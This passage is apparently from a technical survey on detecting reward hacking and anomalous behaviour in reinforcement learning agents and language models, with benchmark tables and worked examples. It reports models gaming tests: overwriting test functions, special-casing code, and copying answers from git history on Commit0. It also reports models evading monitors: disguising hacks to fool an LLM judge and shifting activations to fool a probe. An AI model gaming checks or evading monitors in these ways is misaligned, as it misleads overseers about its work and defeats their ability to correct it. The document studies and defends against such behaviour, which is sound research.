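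The detector uses five conditional variational autoencoders, networks that compress the next state and then reconstruct it with the current state as an extra input. Their reconstruction errors are small for familiar transitions and large for rare ones. The detector sorts the errors from normal runs and picks one as the threshold. It flags a new transition only if the errors of all five networks exceed the threshold. Its overall AUROC was 0.76 to 0.88 across four tasks, higher than that of any of the four rival methods. However, DEXTER did better in three of the tasks when the fault was random noise in the actions.

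The guarantee that the detector will catch a share $1-\delta$ of anomalies is weaker than it sounds. The program has only normal data to calibrate on, so to guarantee 95% it sets the threshold at the 5th percentile of normal errors. Errors on anomalies will exceed the threshold at least 95% of the time, as long as the networks reconstruct anomalies no better than normal transitions. But a single network's errors will also exceed it on 95% of normal transitions. Requiring all five networks to agree lowers the false positive rate, to about 77% if their errors were independent, but it also lowers the detection rate. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false positive rate.

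Normal data are better suited to guaranteeing a limit on false alarms. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes one method, the conformal martingale, which works like a running bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The program starts with a stake of 1 and turns each anomaly score into a p-value, roughly the share of normal scores at least as high. It then multiplies the stake by a factor that is large for small p-values and averages 1 when nothing has changed. With the factor $0.5/\sqrt{p}$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, and three in a row multiply it by 125. An alarm that sounds when the stake reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever sounding in normal conditions, however long the run lasts. This holds only if each p-value is valid given the ones before it. Consecutive steps of one run resemble each other closely, so raw step scores would usually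 break that condition.

### Eight detectors on one lander

Mittag and colleagues published the most systematic comparison of detectors, OOD-RL-Bench, in July 2026. They trained one agent to land a spacecraft in LunarLander, where the agent observes eight numbers (such as position, speed and tilt) and can fire one of three engines or none. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs of up to 500 steps. They then ran the agent 20 times with each of nine kinds of fault, introducing the fault at step 166.

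The table gives averages over all nine faults. The AUROC is the matched-time version, which compares faulty and clean runs at the same step. The false positive rate is the share of clean steps flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of steps after the fault. The delay uses each detector's own threshold. A run with no alarm is given a delay of 334 steps, the number left after the fault begins.

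| Detector | What it scores | AUROC | False positive rate | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Error of the best predicted next state | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Time-series features | Statistics of recent steps | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Kernel density | Rarity of the state among normal ones | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread of the predictions | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing the input | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
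| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the normal average | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | How fast similar trajectories separate | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| CUSUM | Accumulated deviation | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

PEDM is the best at ranking faulty steps above clean ones but the last to raise an alarm. Its threshold is the highest score in held-out normal data, the same rule that failed on HalfCheetah. A faulty step can score well above the clean step at the same moment and still fall below this threshold. The time-series detector ranks steps nearly as well and is more than five times as fast, so it looks like the better choice for a live alarm in this task. However, both would flag more than a third of clean steps if their thresholds were set to catch 95% of faulty ones.

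The Lyapunov detector shows why the comparison at matched times matters. Its ordinary AUROC was 0.90, but its scores also rose towards the end of clean runs, and at matched times it was barely better than chance. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites this drop in its review of earlier detectors. Most of the earlier results, including those for DEXTER and DEEDEE, lack this correction.

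CUSUM performed below chance on average, but this doesn't show that accumulating deviations over time is a bad method in general. The sum's usefulness depends on the measurement being accumulated, and a badly chosen reference mean makes the sum rise in clean runs too.

Performance depended heavily on the type of fault. For each one, this table shows the detector with the highest AUROC:

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False positive rate | Delay in steps |
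|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sensor noise | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Sensor readings drop to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Sensor readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Kernel density | 0.997 | 1% | 0 |
| Engine command sticks | Kernel density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| All movement scaled up | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
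| Scaling grows over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Observations arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Scaling only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

The first four faults, all edits to stored readings, are close to solved here. Faults in the physics are harder to detect, especially when they are small. PEDM's AUROC was 0.61 when Mittag and colleagues increased every change in the lander's state by 15%, and 0.93 when they more than doubled the changes.

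A detector can also find a fault without identifying it. The kernel density detector did best on the stuck engine because the lander soon ended up in strange positions, but the detector would react the same way to anything else that put the lander in those positions.

### Late observations and altered action effects

Late observations are hard to detect because each one shows a state the lander was actually in a few steps earlier, so a detector that looks for rare states finds nothing unusual. Two late observations in a row also form a real transition, and only the action recorded with them can be wrong. PEDM therefore has evidence of the delay only when that action differs from the one the agent took during the original transition.

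This delay is even harder to detect because Mittag and colleagues add it to the benchmark's stored logs after the flight, so the agent flew with up-to-date observations. A real delay would affect the agent's steering, and the resulting clumsy flight might be easier to detect.

With the altered main engine, the physics changes only on steps when that engine fires. On all other steps the next state follows from the current one as before, but the benchmark labels every step after the fault begins as anomalous, which limits the score a one-step detector can reach. If the main engine fired on 30% of steps, a one-step detector that recognised every altered transition and scored the rest as normal would have an AUROC of $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$. PEDM's AUROC of 0.636 may therefore understate how well it detects the altered transitions. Keeping a separate cumulative sum for each action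 might help, since the errors for the main engine would add up without hundreds of normal steps diluting them.

These figures come from one trained agent in one task with eight readings. They can't show whether the ranking would hold for another agent, for camera images or for a task where the agent sees only part of the state. Earlier results give reason to doubt it, since whether PEDM or DEXTER did better depended on the fault and the task. Mittag and colleagues also chose the nine faults and their sizes, so an average over them doesn't estimate how well a detector would handle the faults that occur in practice. They present the numbers as a worked example of the framework, not as a general ranking.

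### A bad strategy in familiar surroundings

None of these detectors will flag an agent that hacked its reward throughout the normal log, for example by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. Its observations are familiar, its actions have their usual effects, and the pattern over time matches what the detectors learned. Haider and colleagues point out that detecting unfamiliar conditions doesn't guarantee anything about how the agent performs in familiar ones.

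PEDM may also miss a new bad habit in the agent. If an agent that used to carry the key to the door starts walking away from the door, PEDM still predicts the result of each step correctly, because the action is one of its inputs. A detector that predicts the next state from the current state alone, as in the work of Prashant and colleagues, could flag the change, but it couldn't tell whether the agent had chosen a different action or the floor had moved it.

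Changes in an agent's surroundings are even harder to separate from changes in behaviour when a task has several agents. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when one agent's policy changes, the observations and rewards of the others can change too. An alarm about one agent's surroundings may therefore be due to another agent's decision. To find unusual decisions directly, a detector has to score the choice of action, for example by comparing it with what a trusted policy would do.

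## Detecting unusual choices by the agent

To judge whether a choice is unusual, a detector needs an estimate of what a normal agent would have done in the same situation. The estimate can come from a trusted policy or from a model fitted to a log of normal runs.

### A car that never merges

Pan and colleagues describe a case that calls for such a detector. In their traffic simulation, cars on a ramp join a busy highway. Most cars follow a model of human driving, and a reinforcement learning policy controls the acceleration of the rest. The designers want short travel times but train the policy on average speed. Policies with small networks merge their cars, which slows the highway slightly, while policies with larger networks stop their cars on the ramp and leave them there.

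Stopping the ramp cars can raise the average speed. In an invented example, 20 highway cars and two ramp cars all travel at 25 metres per second, so the average is 25. If the ramp cars stop and the highway cars speed up to 30, the average rises to 27.3, although two cars never arrive. In the simulation, average travel time rose along with average speed.

The behaviour appeared abruptly once the network passed a certain size, so it was hard to predict from the trend among smaller networks. A dynamics model would also fail to detect it, because a car that brakes and then stands still follows the usual physics.

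### Distance from a trusted policy

Pan and colleagues turned this problem into a benchmark, Polynomaly, in 2022. It has five tasks, each with 10 to 23 policies that differ in network size. One of the authors labelled each policy acceptable or problematic by comparing its true reward with that of the others, and left out the ambiguous ones. The trusted policy is a small or medium-sized network, since these earned a reasonable true reward without hacking. The detector gives each policy a single score:

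1. It runs the unknown policy five times in the traffic tasks, or 32 times in a task where the agent sets social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak.
2. At every tenth step in traffic, and every step in the COVID task, it takes the state that the unknown policy has reached. It computes the action probabilities of the unknown policy, $P$, and of the trusted policy, $Q$, in that state.
3. It measures the distance between $P$ and $Q$.
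4. It combines the distances into their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

The trusted policy's training may not have included some of these states, so its preferences in those states may be a poor guide to what is normal.

The benchmark uses two measures of distance. With $M = \frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad \text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{M(a)}$$

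and the Hellinger measure, written here for a finite set of actions, is

$$\text{Hellinger}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a\left(\sqrt{P(a)} - \sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2$$

Suppose there are two actions, and the unknown policy chooses them with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) while the trusted policy chooses them with probabilities (0.1, 0.9). The square roots are 0.949 and 0.316, so the Hellinger value is $\frac{1}{2}(0.633^2 + 0.633^2) = 0.4$, out of a maximum of 1. Many textbooks call this quantity the squared Hellinger distance and use its root, 0.63, instead. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.37, out of a maximum of 0.69.

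The choice between mean and range matters more than the choice of formula. A traffic run of 270 steps gives 27 comparisons. These two invented runs contain the departure just described, once or throughout:

| Departure from the trusted policy | Distances | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One brief departure | 0.4 once, 0 in the other 26 | 0.015 | 0.4 |
| A constant departure | 0.4 in all 27 | 0.4 | 0 |

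The mean almost hides the brief departure, and the range misses the constant one completely.

The published AUROC figures show the same dependence on the summary:

| Task and fault in the reward | Policies | Problematic | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 | 7 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the ramp | 16 | 9 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
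| Merging, speed in place of travel time | 23 | 7 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 13 | 6 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

No detector performed best on every task, and each fell below 60% on at least one. The third row covers the stopped cars, where both averages were close to chance, meaning the acceptable policies were about as far from the trusted policy as the policies that blocked the ramp were.

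These percentages are based on very few policies. The first task has seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which makes 21 pairs. The detector ranked 17 of them correctly, or 81.0%, and one more correct pair would have added almost five points. Pan and colleagues also report the best F1 score over all thresholds, which on the first task is 0.824 for all three detectors. Flagging every policy would give the same score, because 70% of them are problematic.

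### Comparing where the policies go

A single different choice can change the rest of a run. Suppose a patrol robot turns left at a junction where the trusted policy would almost always turn right, and the two policies act alike everywhere else. Over 100 steps, the mean Hellinger value is only 0.004, even though the robot spends 99 of those steps in a corridor the trusted policy rarely enters.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore compare policies by their occupancy measures. The occupancy measure is the share of time, with later steps discounted, that a policy spends in each state taking each action:

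$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0}\Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a \mid \pi)\,\gamma^t$$

They estimate the difference between two such measures with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell one policy's states and actions from the other's. They used this difference only as a penalty during training, so they report no detection rate. In four realistic environments, including the traffic one, the penalty led to a higher true reward than training on the proxy alone. A penalty on differences in action probabilities was hard to tune in some of these environments.

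A discriminator can learn from two stored logs, so it is useful when nobody can query the trusted network. But a difference in occupancy between the logs doesn't show that the agent chose differently, because the environment can also cause one. For example, a wet floor can send a robot down the wrong corridor.

The same ambiguity affects a check that uses even fewer resources. In *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Zhang, Veeriah and Whiteson simulated a small drone that flies between four places, using 2% of its battery for each clockwise move and 1% for each anticlockwise move. The drone can't store a full log, so the detector uses only its location and the energy it has used since its last charge. It compares that energy with a learned prediction for that location. The alarm rose both when the probability of a clockwise move jumped from 0.1 to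 0.9, the same change as in the Hellinger example, and when a faulty engine used extra power. Zhang, Veeriah and Whiteson present this as a proof of concept and say that simple heuristics work better in the tested tasks.

### Learning normal choices from a log

Often no trusted policy is available, only records of normal behaviour. OIL-AD, by Wang and colleagues, starts with behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the recorded action from the recorded situation. The network is a transformer, so its prediction can also depend on earlier steps. It gives every action a score $q(s,a)$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

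$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{q(s,a')}}$$

OIL-AD treats these scores as estimates of the $Q$-values. Its first feature, action optimality, measures how far the scores of the chosen actions fall below the best available scores over a window of steps. Suppose the clone gives "turn right" a probability of 0.8 and "turn left" 0.1 at $t = 2$ in the key-and-door log. The agent turned left, so the gap is $\ln(0.8/0.1) = 2.08$. If it had turned right, the gap would be zero.

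The other feature, sequential association, measures whether the agent is making progress. OIL-AD computes a value for each state, $v(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,q(s,a)$, and then the rank correlation between these values and time. The correlation is 1 if the value rises at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true values under the best policy at the seven steps of the key-and-door log are 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.73, 0.81, 0.90 and 1.00. The wasted turn lowers the value from 0.81 to 0.73, which reduces the rank correlation to 0.91.

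Cloning alone can't determine these values, because adding the same number to every score in a state raises $v(s)$ by that number without changing the probabilities. Halfway through training, OIL-AD therefore adds a second objective that rewards rising values along normal runs. An isolation forest then draws a boundary around the two features of normal windows, and the detector flags windows outside it.

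The assumption that values rise comes from a theorem about optimal behaviour without randomness. In that setting $V(s_t) = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$, so the value does not fall as long as

$$r_t \le (1-\gamma)\,V(s_{t+1})$$

This holds when the agent receives the same penalty at every step until it reaches a goal, or receives its only reward at the end. It fails when the agent collects rewards along the way. If five coins lie in a row and the agent picks up one per step, the value with a discount factor of 0.9 is 4.10 before the first coin and 1 before the last. The value falls because fewer coins remain, even though the agent has done nothing wrong. The training objective would still push the learned values upwards on such runs, so they would measure progress through a typical run instead of expected reward.

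Wang and colleagues tested the method on taxi trips in Chengdu, ship routes off Australia, and runs of a well-trained agent in LunarLander. To create "policy anomalies", they added detours to the taxi and ship routes and ran much poorer landing agents, which averaged a reward of 57, compared with 281 for the normal agent. To create "perturbed anomalies", they made the taxis move randomly 40% of the time and added noise to the measurements in the other two datasets. The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, for the method and for the best of the other detectors in each case.

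| Dataset | Policy anomalies: OIL-AD | Best other | Perturbed anomalies: OIL-AD | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 99.8 | 96.4 | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| Chengdu taxis | 80.4 | 65.2 | 80.4 | 45.6 |
| Australian ships | 39.6 | 31.3 | 45.5 | 23.7 |

The method works best when all normal runs have one goal. It does less well on ships, which travel to many destinations with no roads to constrain them, and about 70% of the detours it flagged there were false alarms. Training with both objectives gave an average F1 of 74.0 over the six settings, compared with 57.6 for cloning alone and 35.9 for rising values alone.

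Only some of these tests concern the agent's choices, because noise added to measurements is an environmental anomaly. The researchers also tuned every detector for the best F1, which requires labelled anomalies that someone looking for unknown faults doesn't have. The poor landing agents lacked skill, but an agent that hacks its reward may be very competent, so OIL-AD's near-perfect score on LunarLander is little evidence of whether it would detect one.

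### Inferring the goal behind the choices

Behavioural cloning learns what an agent does in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the agent's goal by finding a reward function that would explain its behaviour. The inferred goal may carry over to new situations better than the cloned behaviour does. If every room in the normal log has the door on the right, a detector based on behavioural cloning may flag any left turn as unusual. A detector that had inferred the goal of reaching the door would accept a left turn when the door is on the left.

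Oh and Iyengar (2019) describe their method, in *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, as the first to use inverse reinforcement learning for anomaly detection. Their model assumes that the probability of a run $\tau$ grows exponentially with its total reward, $p(\tau) \propto e^{R(\tau)}$, so a run with 2 more units of reward is about 7.4 times as likely. Training alternates between using a policy to generate sample runs that score well under the current reward function and adjusting that function to score the recorded runs above the samples.

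The reward network has ten output heads, trained on random selections of the data, and their average is the estimated reward $\bar r_\theta(s,a)$. The detector compares it with the mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\bar\sigma_r$ over all observations:

$$n(s,a) = \frac{\bar r_\theta(s,a) - \bar r}{\bar\sigma_r}$$

The detector flags scores below −2. A more cautious version also requires the ten heads to roughly agree, so that a lack of data alone doesn't trigger an alarm.

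One test used the movements of ten people, with a separate reward function for each. The anomalies were mostly other people's journeys inserted into each person's record. When 10% of the journeys were anomalous, the cautious version had an F1 of 0.495, against 0.312 for the best competing method. Its precision was 35%, and fell to 18% when only 5% of the journeys were anomalous. On taxi trips in Porto, where unusually long trips counted as anomalies, the simpler version had an F1 of 0.702, against 0.678 for the best competing method.

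Wang and colleagues object that such methods usually need known dynamics or interaction with the environment, whereas cloning needs only a log. Another problem is that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For example, if the door is always on the right side of the room, the logs fit the goals "reach the door" and "end up on the right-hand side" equally well.

### Tests on reward hacking since 2025

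The experiments so far mostly used detours, noise and weak agents, and Polynomaly covered only a few dozen policies. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) tested detectors that learn what normal behaviour looks like on a larger scale. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes from 15 environments and judged that 21.3% involved reward hacking.

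One detector learns how often each action follows the two before it in normal episodes. It scores a new episode by its perplexity, which rises as the actions become less predictable:

$$\text{PPL} = 2^{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log_2 P(a_i \mid a_{i-2},\, a_{i-1})}$$

The perplexity would be 2 if every action had a probability of one half, and 10 if every action had a probability of one tenth. The detector flags episodes more than two standard deviations above the normal mean. Its F1 was 0.794 on systematic departures from intended behaviour, the category of hacking it was designed to detect. General-purpose detectors fitted to normal episodes scored lower across all categories: 0.696 for an autoencoder that processes sequences, 0.672 for an isolation forest and 0.653 for a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data.

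An unusually low perplexity can also be a sign of trouble. Suppose a normal car that has stood still for two steps has a 95% chance of standing still for a third. The car that never merges would then have a perplexity of about 1.05, close to the minimum of 1, and a detector that flags only high scores would miss it.

Shihab and colleagues combined six detectors and reached an F1 of 0.800, but two of the six compare the training reward with the true objective, which people often can't measure. Some of the figures are also odd. A classifier trained on labelled examples of hacking scored only 0.600, worse than the three general-purpose methods, and they report the AUROC of the combined system as 0.808 in one place and 0.863 in another.

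Other recent tests concern language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learned from people's preferences scores each answer. The language model before this training is a natural baseline. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compresses answers into the features that its reward model uses, and measures the Mahalanobis distance of each new answer from the earlier model's answers. Hacked answers, which exploit flaws in the reward model to score highly, were consistently further away than normal ones. GPT-4 labelled the answers, so the result shows that the distance agrees with GPT-4's judgement of what counts as hacking.

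Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, combine a baseline policy with inverse reinforcement learning. If training moves a model from $\pi_0$ to $\pi_E$ in the standard way, the reward behind the change satisfies

$$R(x,\tau) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi_E(\tau \mid x)}{\pi_0(\tau \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt } x$$

where $\tau$ is the answer and $\beta$ controls how strongly training held the model near its starting point. An answer that has become ten times as likely therefore has a reward $2.3\beta$ higher than one whose probability hasn't changed. To estimate $R$ without calculating these probabilities, the program shows a network one answer from the trained model among several from the baseline, and trains it to pick out the new one.

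It then splits the network's score into features and compares their contributions on known hacked answers with their usual ones. A feature counts as suspicious if it adds to the reward on those answers and its contribution is more than two standard deviations above normal. The method detected hacked answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for thresholds on the proxy. It is also more informative than a distance alone, because a person can examine which features contributed to the change. But it needs examples of each kind of hacking in advance, so it is better suited to recognising known faults than to discovering new ones.

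### When a better agent looks anomalous

Pan and colleagues require a trusted policy to have an acceptable reward, not the highest possible one. A better policy must act differently somewhere, and a distance measures how much the two policies differ but not whether the difference helps or harms. This may be why the averages did so badly on the stopped cars, where the trusted network had only one layer of four units. Larger networks could differ from it by merging more skilfully or by not merging at all.

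The COVID task is a more awkward case. The larger policy tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so it did well on public health and the economy. Pan and colleagues count it as misaligned because their true reward also includes a penalty for the political damage of imposing rules before people can see a reason for them. Someone who gave that penalty less weight might call the same policy an improvement, although its distance from the trusted policy would be the same.

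Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking using a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Hacking occurs when optimising that proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy, so a policy can differ greatly from the base policy without hacking. Applying the definition requires measuring the true reward, at least on a sample of runs. For the merging cars, timing a few complete journeys would show whether the true reward had fallen, which the action probabilities can't show.

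A small distance can be misleading too. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a language model can adopt a flattering tone while barely changing its overall KL divergence from the original model. Suppose training raises the share of answers with a flattering opening from 1% to 50%. That change adds about 1.6 to the divergence. If ordinary changes of wording add 0.1 for each of 200 tokens, they add 20, so the flattery is a small part of the total.

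### Training an agent against a detector

Once a detector works, an obvious next step is to train the agent with a penalty for whatever the detector flags. Pan and colleagues suggested this in 2022 and warned that training would then optimise the policy against the detector, so the detector would have to withstand that optimisation. Developers already commonly penalise one policy distance, the KL divergence, when training language models. The flattering model shows how an agent can gain reward while incurring only a small KL penalty.

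Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested two detectors of reward hacking on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The model was learning to solve programming problems and could also overwrite the function that runs the tests. Both detectors recognised hacking directly instead of measuring distance from a baseline. One was a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, and the other was a larger language model that judged the answers. Most training runs still ended in reward hacking when flagged answers received a simple penalty.

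The model evaded the judge by making its hacks look legitimate. The share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% in unmonitored training to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. The model evaded the probe at first by finding hacks that the probe had always scored too low. Later its activations also changed, so the same text scored lower than it would have with the original model's activations.

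A detector's accuracy before training did not reliably predict how well it would suppress hacking during training. Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by taking the correct labels and flipping some at random. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real ones that were equally or more accurate. This is because a real detector makes the same mistake every time it sees the same trick, so the agent can learn to exploit it, which it can't do with random errors. With the 90% accurate simulated detector, hacking had a lower expected reward than an honest attempt (0.8 versus about 1.25).

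Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but put more pressure on the model to evade the probe. At the highest setting, with a penalty proportional to the detector's score, 40% of runs collapsed into producing only wrong answers that kept the score low. Dropping flagged answers from the training data, instead of penalising them, prevented the shift in activations, although the model could still use hacks that the probe already missed. Hacking was also less common on easier problems. Without any detector, the model learned to hack in every run on the hard problems but in only 60% of runs on the easiest set, probably because honest solutions earned rewards more often.

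Two other studies from late 2026 are more encouraging about detectors that read activations. *HackTrace* (2026) reports that a coding agent evaded a word-based detector used as a penalty, while a detector based on activations kept working on the agent's own output. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), detectors used only to lower the reward during training still caught nearly all of a fixed set of hacked answers afterwards. When the researchers instead included each detector's score in the loss function, so that training could adjust the activations to lower it, none of the four detectors raised an alarm in any of its three runs. Wong and colleagues found that the probe was evaded even with an ordinary reward penalty, so leaving the detector out of the loss function reduces the risk of evasion but doesn't remove it.

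Developers might keep a separate detector out of training and use it only for checking. This is sensible, but the second detector may share the weaknesses of the first. After the model trained against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30% to 34%.

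## Finding unforeseen behaviour by comparing groups of agents

The detectors in those training experiments looked for kinds of reward hacking that people had already described, but a new kind may not match any of those descriptions. Zhong and colleagues examined a transcript in which a coding agent ran `git log`, which lists a project's recorded changes, on a task where those changes included the correct fix. When they asked the language model Claude Opus 4.6 whether this action was suspicious, it called the action "a routine investigation step". After they described the exploit and asked again, it flagged the action immediately.

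Zhong and colleagues' tool Hodoscope, the subject of an April 2026 paper, describes each action in words and then compares groups of agents. It suggests what a person should read first and leaves the verdict to them. Zhong and colleagues call this unsupervised monitoring because nobody has to specify in advance what misbehaviour looks like. In their 2026 post about the tool, *hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision*, they add that language-model monitors often accept an agent's sophisticated excuse for cheating, possibly because developers train agents and monitors in similar ways.

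### From transcripts to a map

The groups can be different models on one benchmark, or one model under different conditions. The software by Zhong and colleagues can also group runs by score or by any other label stored with them. It works as follows:

1. It splits each transcript into actions. An action is one tool call together with the text the tool returned.
2. A language model summarises each action in two lines of about ten words. One line states what the agent did, and the other gives the apparent purpose.
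3. An embedding model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers.
4. A method called t-SNE reduces each list to two numbers, which places similar actions near each other on a flat map. The program temporarily adds slightly shifted copies of the smaller groups' actions, so that large groups don't determine the layout.
5. For each group, the program estimates how densely its actions fill each part of the map. It places a small bell-shaped bump on every action and averages the bumps.
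6. It subtracts the average density of the other groups and colours the map red where the result is positive.

Each summary here covers a single action, unlike SySLLM's, which cover a whole policy. It omits the names of files, libraries and functions, so a command that prints lines 360 to 380 of a particular file becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file". If the names were kept, the map might group actions by software project instead of by behaviour. The line about the action's purpose is a guess, and it could well give an innocent purpose for `git log`. A reader can click on any point on the map to see the original action.

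With $K$ groups, and $\hat f_g(p)$ for the density of group $g$ at point $p$, the density difference is

$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g}\hat f_{g'}(p)$$

A reader can explore the coloured map or follow a suggested reading order. The order starts with the action that has the largest density difference. After that, the program repeatedly picks the action with the highest score:

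$$\text{score}(i) = w\big(\Delta_g(x_i)\big)\cdot\min_{j \in S}\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert$$

$x_i$ is the action's position on the map, and $S$ is the set of actions already on the list. The weight $w$ ranges from 0.1 to 1 for positive differences and from 0 to 0.1 for negative ones.

The following numbers are invented. There are three groups, A is the one under review, and its density differences range from −0.10 to 0.27 across the map. The first action on the list was a search through a project's history, and three candidates compete for second place:

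| Candidate | Density in A | In B | In C | Difference | Weight | Distance from first action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another search through the history | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Running the tests | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.40 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 3.0 | 0.24 |
| A seldom-used command | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.40 |

Every group, including group A, runs the tests more than it does anything else in the table, and the difference for group A is slightly negative. The rarely used command comes second because it is unlike the action already on the list. Choosing dissimilar actions keeps the list from filling up with copies of one behaviour. The distances are only a rough guide, since t-SNE keeps close neighbours together but distorts longer distances.

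### A benchmark that contained its own answers

Zhong and colleagues tried Hodoscope on three sets of transcripts with over 63,000 actions in total. To measure its performance, they used fixed rules to count clear cases of misbehaviour, such as edits to a test file, in the group under review.

| Testbed | Group under review | Actions | Clear misbehaviour | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | MiniMax-M2.5 | 940 | 163 (17.3%) | 14 other models, 17,563 actions |
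| ImpossibleBench | GPT-5 on impossible tasks | 26,375 | 297 (1.1%) | GPT-5 on the original tasks, 6,966 actions |
| SWE-bench | iQuest-Coder-V1 | 4,006 | 132 (3.3%) | Four other models, 7,853 actions |

Zhong and colleagues made a new discovery on Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been cut from real software libraries. On the map for MiniMax-M2.5, a red cluster contained commands that dealt with project history. The benchmark supplied each library with its full history, so the model could look up the missing code and copy it. In each of the three cases, the researchers needed less than ten minutes and read at most 12 actions.

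OpenHands, which runs a public ranking that includes Commit0, then removed the history and tested the models again. Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, reports the results:

| Model | Score before | Score after | Runtime before | Runtime after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
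| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

MiniMax-M2.5 lost more than half its score and took nearly four times as long, which is strong evidence that it relied on the shortcut. The evidence is weaker for some of the other models. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the benchmark has 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from eight solved tasks to three, and each of the other models lost only two. Agents' results can vary that much between runs. DeepSeek's model also became faster after the fix, although losing a shortcut should slow an agent down. Neubig cautiously takes the smaller drops as a sign that several models made some use of the history.

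The other two testbeds contained known problems. ImpossibleBench consists of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. Hodoscope's map separated several ways of cheating: changing what a test expects, adding special cases to the code, and storing hidden variables to satisfy a test. On SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, the developers of iQuest-Coder-V1 had used outdated files that exposed later fixes. Only 79 of the model's 4,006 actions involved `git log`, but they formed a visible cluster.

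### How soon a reader reaches the problem

Zhong and colleagues measured how far down the suggested list the first clear case of misbehaviour appeared. They repeated this ten times, each with a random half of the actions, and then removed or replaced parts of the method. The table gives average positions, and smaller numbers are better.

| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
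| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without any density weighting | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With older, weaker models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The full method cut the reading by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random order. The smallest gain was on Commit0, where more than one action in six was a clear violation, so a reader would have found one quickly in almost any order.

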